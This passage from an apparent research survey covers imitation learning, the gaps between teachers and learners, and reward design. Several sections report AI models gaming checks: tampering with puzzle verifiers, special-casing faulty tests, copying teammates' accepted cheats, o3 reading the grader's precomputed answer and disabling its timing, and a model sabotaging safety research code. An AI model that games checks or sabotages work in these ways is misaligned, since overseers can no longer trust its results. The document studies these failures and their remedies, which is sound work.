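- *Infer and edit* first writes down the norm, then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met refusal.
- *Theory of mind* keeps estimates of what each member believes the norm to be.

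The modules helped, though unevenly. Direct edit did best, following the norm in about 61% of cases on average. Norms that required a single insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest to follow. When a norm required a word to appear an exact number of times, the average success rate was only 17%.

In the main test, individual members also had *idiosyncratic habits*, such as adding a star or using the word "velmish", but nobody refused to talk to a newcomer who left these out. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied any of the habits. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which use the refusals as evidence, copied somewhat less but did not solve the problem.

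The modules' written descriptions show where some of the errors arose. In one community, the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the theory-of-mind module's description listed the lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" as required in every response and gave each a made-up function. In another, the norm was to include a star, but the contrastive module's description listed "velmish" as required in every response. Copying tended to rise even as the descriptions captured the true norm more accurately, because a description could state the norm correctly and still include the habits.

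Wynn and colleagues also tested newcomers when copying left less room to answer. They limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that understood which behaviour mattered could have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all combinations. With Gemma 4 31B, the model that had worked best in the modules, both fell by more than half.

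Preschool children do better than the language models in a comparable situation. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Keupp and colleagues in which children copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying led to a material loss. The children's behavior fits the prediction of the norm account, unlike the language models' results.

However, the evidence that the models kept copying despite the drawbacks is partly indirect. Wynn and colleagues infer it from the falls in accuracy and norm-following, which were largest for the combinations that had copied most before. But norm-following may also have fallen because sonnets and long lists made a small emoji harder to notice.

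The direct-edit prompt asked the model to make the message consistent with "the communication patterns observed", so a model that copied the stars was following its instructions. The contrastive module provides stronger evidence because it copied habits even though its prompt defined a norm as something whose violation leads to exclusion and asked for the minimal rule that explained the difference.

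These experiments show that several language models often fail to separate a rule from the habits around it when they have to infer the rule from examples and refusals. They don't show how models handle ordinary norms. An arbitrary emoji rule gives no hint of its purpose, but a workplace rule against sharing customers' addresses has an obvious one, and models have probably read about similar rules. Real communities also sometimes explain their objections. Wynn and colleagues tested one newcomer at a time, on one set of questions, and the models in their modules were weaker than the best available in late 2026.

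### A record or a lesson

How much a learner should copy depends partly on why the demonstrator acted. In an experiment described in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, 14-month-old infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with her forehead. The infants copied this odd method when the adult's hands were free, but used their own hands when she had wrapped hers in a cloth, as if cold. A common interpretation is that the infants inferred that an adult with free hands must have had a reason for choosing her forehead, while the adult in the cloth had no alternative.

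A learner can treat a demonstration literally, as a record of what someone did, or as a lesson that someone designed for it. The difference can be large. Suppose a learner cannot see what a step does and thinks it equally likely to be useful or useless. People always include useful steps. When they are simply doing the task, they also include a given useless step 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an observed step is useful is then

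0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%.

A careful teacher might include a useless step only 2% of the time, which raises the figure to 98%. Copying everything therefore makes sense for a learner that believes it is being taught. The children in Horner and Whiten's pilot study, who thought the game was about copying, may have believed this. The same belief misleads a learner that is learning from an unedited recording of somebody at work.

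Behavioural cloning fits recorded actions in the same way whether a teacher chose them or a camera happened to capture them. The same question arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a pause may or may not reveal a goal.

### Separating the purpose from the habit

Varied demonstrators make personal habits easier to detect. If one driver in five has a pointless habit, the chance that three randomly chosen drivers all have it is less than 1%. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training their agent with noisy experts and with experts whose goals differ from its own, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. Variety can't expose a habit that all the demonstrators share, perhaps because they learned it from one another. The language models in Wynn and colleagues' experiments also copied individual members' habits even though not everyone in the community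 shared them.

*Filtering* removes the irrelevant parts of demonstrations before training. *Extraneousness-Aware Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cook who wipes away sweat while cutting potatoes. Its method learns to match moments at the same stage of a task across several videos and discards moments that have no match. In simulation, the researchers inserted irrelevant movements into demonstrations for a robot arm. Filtering raised the success rate from 77% with plain cloning to 85% for reaching a target, from 66% to 79% for pushing an object, and from 55% to 83% for stirring.

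The method assumes that more than half of each video is relevant and that irrelevant movements don't line up across videos. If a demonstrator tapped the top of the puzzle box at the same point in every video, the method would probably treat the tapping as a regular stage of the task. A filter could also discard a safety check that only one careful demonstrator performs.

*Demonstrations chosen to teach* can provide the missing contrast. A demonstrator who opens the puzzle box once with the tapping and once without it shows that the tapping is unnecessary. This is an intervention, like switching the brake light by hand, but the teacher carries it out. But the teacher has to guess which details the learner might mistake for essential, and a person showing a car how to brake may never think of the dashboard light. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out for themselves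 whether the community would have rejected a message without a particular behaviour.

*Stated reasons* are more direct. A driver who notes "stopped to answer a colleague" shows that the pause had nothing to do with the door. Wynn and colleagues withheld this kind of help because a model that was told the norm would only have to follow an instruction. But people don't always know why they do things, and they seldom explain every step. Reasons may also help little if the learner doesn't use them to choose its actions, as in the larger mazes of the procedure-cloning experiments.

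## What demonstrations leave out and what they pass on

Varied demonstrators, filters and stated reasons can help a learner drop actions that the expert did not need, but they do not supply actions that only the learner needs. For example, an expert who already knows where something is will never show how to search for it. Demonstrations can also contain shortcuts that nobody noticed during collection. Both problems weaken the safety case for imitation, which assumes that an agent will be competent and honest if it stays close to competent behaviour.

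### An expert who knows which door to open

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent facing N doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code that the agent doesn't know. The other doors open freely. One of them, picked at random for each attempt, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a reward of -2. An agent that can't tell which door hides the 2 does best to work out the code by trial and error and collect 1 every time.

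The expert knows where the 2 is and opens that door at once. To a learner without this knowledge, the demonstrations look like random choices among the N − 1 unlocked doors, so it learns to choose at random. It finds the good door with probability 1/(N − 1) and loses 2 otherwise, which gives an average of

2/(N − 1) − 2(N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

With ten doors, that is −1.56. The expert earns 2, and an agent that ignored the expert and learned the code would earn 1. More demonstrations would not help, because the copier already matches the expert as well as its information allows. Reinforcement learning after imitation would also be difficult, because the copier never tries the coded door. It would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

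Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. A perfect imitator takes each action with the expert's average probability across all the situations that look the same to the imitator. The *imitation gap* is the loss that arises when the expert acts on information the imitator lacks.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the learner could easily get the information it lacks. One of two doors hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening for the tiger has a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so an agent that copies the expert opens a door at random and averages −45. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens first gets 9 (ignoring discounting). But no demonstration includes listening, and DAgger would not add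 any that do, because the expert would answer every query by naming the right door.

A better-informed expert can therefore be a worse teacher. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the goal is at one end of a corridor, and only the expert can see which. Suppose each end is ten squares from the start and the learner sees only one square ahead. A sensible searcher would walk to one end and turn back if necessary, which takes 19 steps on average. A learner that copies the expert steps left or right at random until it can see an end, and takes 91 on average. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

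### Using a reward, or a guess about the cost of looking

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, called ADVISOR, imitates the expert only where imitation can work. For each state s, training minimises

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss,

where w(s) is a weight between 0 and 1. To set the weight, they train an auxiliary policy that only imitates, using what the learner can see. If it reproduces the expert's action confidently, w is close to 1. With ten doors, it can give the right door a probability of only one in nine, so w is low and the agent learns mainly from the reward. Across 13 tasks, the method outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and simpler combinations of the two. It needs a reward, however, which the agent might exploit.

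Vuorio and colleagues propose a method that needs no reward signal. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a range of plausible reward functions from the demonstrations. The designer then adds a prior, a probability distribution over the penalty for exploring in ways the expert never showed. The agent uses both to plan, weighing the penalty for finding out more against the risk of acting in ignorance. When there is no imitation gap, it can simply behave like the expert.

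The designer's guess about the cost doesn't always need to be accurate. In the tiger example, listening is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 55, because the alternative loses 45 on average and the gold is worth 10. But the method requires a simulator and a list of features from which the true reward can be calculated. The designer also has to identify the important exploratory actions, which the demonstrations leave out.

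### Answering without knowing

People who write example answers for a language model know things that the model doesn't. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) gives the example of a writer who knows which state Joe Biden represented in the Senate. If the model never learned this, fine-tuning on the writer's answer teaches it to name some state when it should say "I don't know". Conversely, a writer who doesn't know an answer and writes "I don't know" may teach the model to withhold an answer it could have recalled.

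Like the expert's knowledge of the doors, what the writer remembered or consulted is missing from the demonstration. The model is shown only that a question of this kind got a confident, detailed answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether removing such answers helps. They broke each answer in 3,468 example conversations into separate claims. For each factual claim, a helper model wrote five questions, and the untrained model answered each one twice. They treated the claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The helper model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

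Qwen 3 4B, a small model, was then asked to write biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, it refused four requests, and evidence supported only 36% of its claims. After training on the rewritten answers, it refused 252 requests, and evidence supported 56% of its claims. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, so the model had become more cautious, not more knowledgeable. Almost all its refusals were about people or things on which the ordinarily fine-tuned model made false claims, although in another test it also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

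Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause a different kind of error. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn examples containing new facts more slowly than other examples, and that false answers increase in proportion to how many of these examples the model has learned. One explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that a main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb the storage of similar old ones.

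Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable. They then varied the names in made-up facts. Learning that a fictional town called "Bergadena" was in Greece made the model misplace real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers in place of town names caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. The identifiers should have done as much harm as the town names if the damage came only from a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer.

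*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what a model knows about earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues cut the 15-point loss to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The knowledge-mismatch hypothesis could still be true despite the interference result. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly before, but a copied habit of answering should do the most harm on questions that the model could never answer. Becker and colleagues' biographies included many such questions, and removing the unknown claims led to far more refusals there. Copying a better-informed writer may therefore teach a model to guess, and the new facts may also damage some of what it knew.

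### A teacher with a magnified view

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models that answer questions about images became overconfident and searched less after on-policy distillation. The teacher saw an enlarged crop of the part of the image containing the answer, while the student saw only the whole image. The part containing the answer filled a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input but 68% of the teacher's. The crop alone raised the untrained model's accuracy on one test from 50.6% to 77.2%.

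Better training on the same view cannot remove all of the difference between student and teacher. Suppose two photographs look identical to the student, but the teacher can see that a truck's cab is red in one and blue in the other. The student's best policy is to give each colour a probability of 50%, and its average loss stays at 0.69 however long it trains. Dai and colleagues call this part of the loss the *observation residual*. Zooming in would remove it, but the teacher already has the close-up and never zooms, so the student has no example of zooming to copy. The student can, however, completely copy the teacher's habit of answering directly and confidently, because it does not depend on what the close-up shows.

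Dai and colleagues examined four published student models and a model trained with their own method, LEAP. All five started from the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Says "yes" to false claims about images | Uses its zoom tool when free to choose | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Vision-OPD | 52.5% | 49.7% | 76.8% |
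| VAD | 61.0% | 58.7% | 79.1% |
| OPD-Aha | 49.2% | 22.8% | 80.5% |
| OPD-V | 62.8% | 7.1% | 77.4% |
| LEAP | 45.3% | 87.3% | 82.2% |

Imitation made the four students more accurate on the benchmarks. But they also agreed with false claims more often and were much less likely to decline to answer when the researchers masked the evidence. Using the zoom tool lowered their accuracy, while it raised the untrained model's, so the students had not simply learned to see well enough without it.

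LEAP combines imitation with rewards. The student still learns what to answer by imitating the teacher. It learns where to look from a reward based on how closely the region it chooses overlaps the teacher's crop. It learns when to look through training that makes it more likely to zoom on questions it tends to get wrong when answering directly. On one benchmark, the trained model did as well when it chose its own views (69.6%) as when it was given the correct region (69.5%).

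Rewarding only a correct final answer lowered the share of zooms that found the right region to 43%, compared with 79% for LEAP. This happened because the student could still see the whole image and often answered correctly without looking in the right place. When it zoomed and then answered correctly, the zoom had missed the evidence 54% of the time.

However, LEAP does not restore the untrained model's caution. The trained model answers "yes" to false claims about 10 points more often than before training, and declines to answer about masked evidence 35.5 points less often. Part of its accuracy comes from zooming rather than training, since the untrained model reaches 75.4% with the same procedure.

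### A few cheating examples in the training data

Missing information is harmful even when every demonstration is honest, and some demonstrations may also include cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. The proxy reward is passing a program's check of the solution, but the model can tamper with the files so that the check passes without a real solution. The researchers could also test whether the model's expression solved the original puzzle, which gave them an exact true reward that they withheld from training.

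They first collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's model o4-mini and, following common practice, kept those that passed the check. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept (fewer than 200) were cheats.

Without fine-tuning on this set, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on the set before the same training. These models hardly cheated at first, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time when it always chose its most probable token. As cheating rose, some models abandoned correct methods they had been using.

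Reinforcement learning can reward cheating only if the model sometimes cheats, and GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. This may explain why so few examples can matter. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model cheating in 1% of its answers, and it writes 16 answers to each puzzle. About 15% of these groups of answers will contain at least one cheat. If one cheat passes and the other 15 answers fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for a success in a group where half the answers succeed.

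The cheating rate stayed low in some models, near zero throughout for Llama 3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. To see whether more cheating examples would change this, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time with all three sets, but it started sooner when the set contained more cheats. The other two models' cheating rates levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the solutions were cheats, and at 45–52% when 10% or 20% were.

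The 5% set contained fewer cheats than the original set, only 100, but had a much larger effect on Llama 3.2-3B. For that model, the proportion of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Model families also differ in ways that these experiments don't explain. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some kinds of cheating readily took up other kinds, while Qwen 3 models did so to a significant degree only when explicitly asked to cheat.

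Cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages. Another language model judged which solutions were cheats, but its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial. The cheats differed in kind from those in the puzzles, which suggests that the model had learned more than one particular trick.

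Removing the cheating demonstrations before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. Penalising detected cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well. Instructions not to tamper reduced cheating but badly damaged honest performance. The original filter had failed because it used the same faulty check as the reward, so successful cheats passed as good demonstrations.

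### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

A model may still learn to cheat after every cheating answer is filtered out of its training data if it also copies the reasoning that led to the remaining answers. In the online post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. A model could pass every visible test only by treating the wrong one as a special case instead of writing a correct program.

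The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the data by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers and their reasoning, without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction during training, cheating fell.

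A model can reason about how to cheat and still write an honest program. In one example, the model wrote that it would adapt its function to fit an incorrect test, but then produced a correct function. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on such reasoning can encourage cheating even when every final answer is correct.

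One commenter asked whether nearly all the reasoning was as suspicious as the examples in the post, which would make the result less surprising. Azarbal replied that most of it was not. In a random sample of ten passages, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline. The same commenter suspected that filtering had removed the problems where cheating came naturally, leaving a set in which talk of cheating was unusually prominent. The researchers answered that they could often keep an honest answer even to those problems, because they chose from ten attempts.

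Another commenter thought the model used as a judge might have missed some cheats. Azarbal said that the set had only 146 examples, that manual checks had found and removed two or three missed cheats, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another objection was to the claim that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats alone. The ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat, so the model may have learned to cheat mainly when told to, which would make the comparison misleading.

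The most important missing test is training on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, something in the programs would have to be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, which provides some indirect evidence. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. Every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. This makes it less likely that the effect depends entirely on hidden patterns that only the model that wrote the answers can pick up.

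So correct final answers are not always enough, at least when the reasoning comes from a model instructed to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues think this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The result also suggests that the effect depends on how often the learner already cheats. The reasoning may introduce the idea of cheating to a model that rarely does it, while the honest final answers may matter more for a model that cheats often.

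### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

An agent can also pick up cheating from a demonstration without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language model agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' programs, labeled by whether an automatic check had accepted them. The check accepted all programs that passed the visible tests and no others, so it rejected honest solutions and accepted cheats.

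In teams running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 7% of those that worked alone. The agents that cheated after seeing a teammate do so wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's exactly.

The accepted cheat might have given agents permission, a method or both. To separate these, Vaid changed the label but kept the cheat the same. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission also increased cheating without a method. Of 68 lone agents told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this.

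But agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated. Like Wynn and colleagues' newcomers, many agents copied behaviour despite evidence that the community did not want it. Unlike the newcomers, they also had something to gain, because no honest program could pass the faulty test.

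The habit persisted only in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed a cheating agent in networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

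Not every model copied the cheats either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a different experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Warnings from honest teammates helped most before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the shared record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting programs only after they pass hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, because agents could no longer learn the method from them, but Vaid leaves testing this to future experiments.

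## Do denser rewards produce more reward hacking or less?

The coding agents in Vaid's experiments had to get past only one automatic check. An obvious remedy is to score the work more often. Some supporters of process supervision expect this to reduce reward hacking, because an agent judged at every step has less room to cheat. Critics expect the opposite, because each additional score is another proxy for the agent to exploit.

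Whether denser rewards produce more hacking depends largely on how the scores combine. Suppose a designer sets up ten checks, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the agent gets no reward unless it passes all ten, it can cheat through the whole task only if all ten have flaws, a one-in-ten-billion chance. If the agent instead gets a separate reward for each check and these are added together, a single flaw lets it raise its score without doing better work. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, compared with 10% for a single check at the end. Real flaws aren't independent, since a judge that overrates long answers will probably do so at every step. But designers usually add step rewards together, so the second calculation is closer to what agents face.

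### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An agent that was still learning to balance would rarely reach the goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

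Ng, Harada and Russell, who developed potential-based shaping to prevent such loops, also mention a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Neither trick would have earned anything if the agent had been rewarded only for reaching the goal or winning the match. Both worked because the agent could collect the extra reward repeatedly without getting closer to finishing. A programmer who notices such a loop can remove it by penalizing steps back, but people who give rewards by hand, one step at a time, tend to leave such loops in place.

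### How people reward a virtual dog

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. A parent who gives a child a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to think "I want more stickers" or "that was the right thing to do". The two interpretations lead to the same behaviour when the task is a single action, but can lead to different behaviour when it takes several steps.

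In the main task, a virtual dog started in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. It had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner, without entering the four garden squares. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece. They responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a biscuit (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

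Most people praised correct moves and scolded wrong ones, or praised any move onto the path. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that a dog could walk for a net gain. Loops through the garden counted only if the person's own answers implied that the dog would think the scolding worth it. Another 40 people used a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and 36 of them also created loops. This suggests that the loops did not arise only because words like "good dog" made people treat the scale as a form of conversation.

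Suppose a teacher gives a dog 0.5 for each correct move, −0.5 for each wrong one and 1 for entering the house. The dog can go straight home by moving up, up, right, right. It can also move up once and then repeat a loop of four moves: up, right, down into the garden, and left back onto the path. Three of those moves count as correct and one as wrong, so the dog gains 1 each time it completes the loop.

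| Discount factor γ | Straight home | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The dog gains from circling only if it gives enough weight to later rewards. Ho, Littman and colleagues make this point about loops in general in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier report on the same research. A learner that considers only the immediate response has no reason to accept a scolding now for the sake of praise later.

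People may keep rewarding the early steps after a dog has learned them. In the 2015 experiments, 37 people trained a single dog that was scripted to improve over several days and then walk a loop on the last day. Some had reduced their praise by then, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total reward.

The most direct test in the later work used dogs that really learned. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to train dogs controlled by different algorithms. Some algorithms maximised the total reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Others treated each response as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

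P(target behaviour | history) ∝ P(target behaviour) × product of P(response | situation, action, target behaviour)

Such a learner treats praise as evidence that the step was right, so it has no reason to repeat the step just to get more praise.

People generally taught the second kind of dog the whole task. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but often walked around on it collecting praise instead of entering the house. Their trainers did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps to stop this, and even gave slightly more of them to the dogs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. A simulated teacher that punished backward steps and gave a large reward for entering the house could train every type of dog, so the task itself was not too hard.

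Human feedback can be accurate about each step and still be a bad reward when added up across steps. Training people to recognise good steps more reliably would not solve this problem, and might encourage them to praise every good step.

### TAMER's answer

Knox and Stone (2009) had already designed an agent to suit this kind of feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, they describe TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. Supervised learning then fits a function H(s, a) that predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s, and the agent chooses

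the action a with the highest H(s, a).

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would also count the discounted approval it expected from all later steps. TAMER leaves out this future approval, on the assumption that a person judging an action has already considered where it will lead. The agent therefore has no incentive to walk into the garden just to be praised on the way out. MONA uses a similar restriction to prevent plans that an overseer does not understand.

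The restriction removes the incentive to loop but cannot correct poor feedback. About two-fifths of the people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment tended to praise any step onto the path, whichever way the dog was going. If the praise is the same in both directions, a TAMER agent has no reason to prefer going forward. The agent also depends on the trainer to see which steps will be useful later.

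In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the weight a learner gives to future rewards affects people's success in training it. Participants trained simulated dogs on a row of four squares with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door, so the trainer had to lure it away before teaching it to return from every square. People succeeded with 47–51% of the dogs that ignored future rewards, but with only 22–25% of those with a discount factor of 0.9. A computer-optimised teacher could train all of these dogs equally fast, in about 11 steps on average, so the difference reflects how people teach rather than what the dogs could learn.

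Ignoring the future was not enough to make a dog easy to teach. Two other types of dog also ignored it but summed or averaged all the feedback they had received, and people succeeded with only 26–33% of them. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people teach best when a learner also responds strongly to the latest feedback. This was especially useful in this task because trainers had to reverse their earlier instructions.

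Agents may also have less need to ignore future rewards when a task has no natural end. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) found that people's generally positive feedback caused agents to loop in tasks that ended at a goal, because reaching the goal stopped the rewards. When they changed simple tasks so that training continued after the agent reached the goal, agents that valued future rewards could learn successfully.

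### Cheating at the only check

Rewarding only the final result avoids such loops, but the whole reward then depends on one check. The models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat because tampering with the check earned the same reward as solving the puzzle.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. Its code searched the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that instead of doing the work. The code also disabled a command that the grader needed to time it properly. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only eight of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks the rate was higher in the first set partly because the model could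 see the full scoring code.

METR ran these tests on finished models and did not know exactly which rewards OpenAI had used to train them. The results show that models will exploit a final check, but not whether training with a sparse reward caused this.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic observed a model learning to hack its reward. They told the model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the company's real coding tasks, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program with the code for success before any test could fail, so that the tests appeared to have passed even though the program did not solve the task.

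As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also became worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

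One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model normally associates cheating with other kinds of misconduct, and that permission weakens the association. They did not test a denser reward for comparison, but their results make its effect on cheating more important, since an exploited reward may affect much more than the task it was meant to teach.

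### Step rewards for a video-editing agent

The most informative direct comparison is in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The study used 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 test tasks from six others, and ran each test four times.

The tasks covered four stages of editing. In the first three, the agent chose clips, put them in order or decided where to cut them. Each took the untrained model between 15 and 22 turns on average. In the last stage, called Fine Cut, the agent added dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence of pictures and produced the finished video. This stage took 87 turns.

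Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the agent. The first used only a score for the finished work. The second added a step reward throughout training, for which another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times. The third used the same step reward at first, then phased it out between the 20th and 30th of the 50 training updates. Each turn's advantage was

outcome advantage + λ × step advantage,

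where λ was 0.5 for the fixed step reward and fell from 0.5 to zero in the phased version. The step advantage compared a turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task.

| Reward used in training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
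| Outcome and fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and phased-out step reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed step reward, the agent looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. These habits are usually good and seem to have helped early in training. But after update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of its allowance before submitting anything. On the clip-selection task it scored 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657 and barely above the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every clip.

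The step judge could approve another look at the footage regardless of whether the agent had already seen enough. This seems the most likely explanation for the pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent came to overuse good habits, but they offer this only as a possible interpretation.

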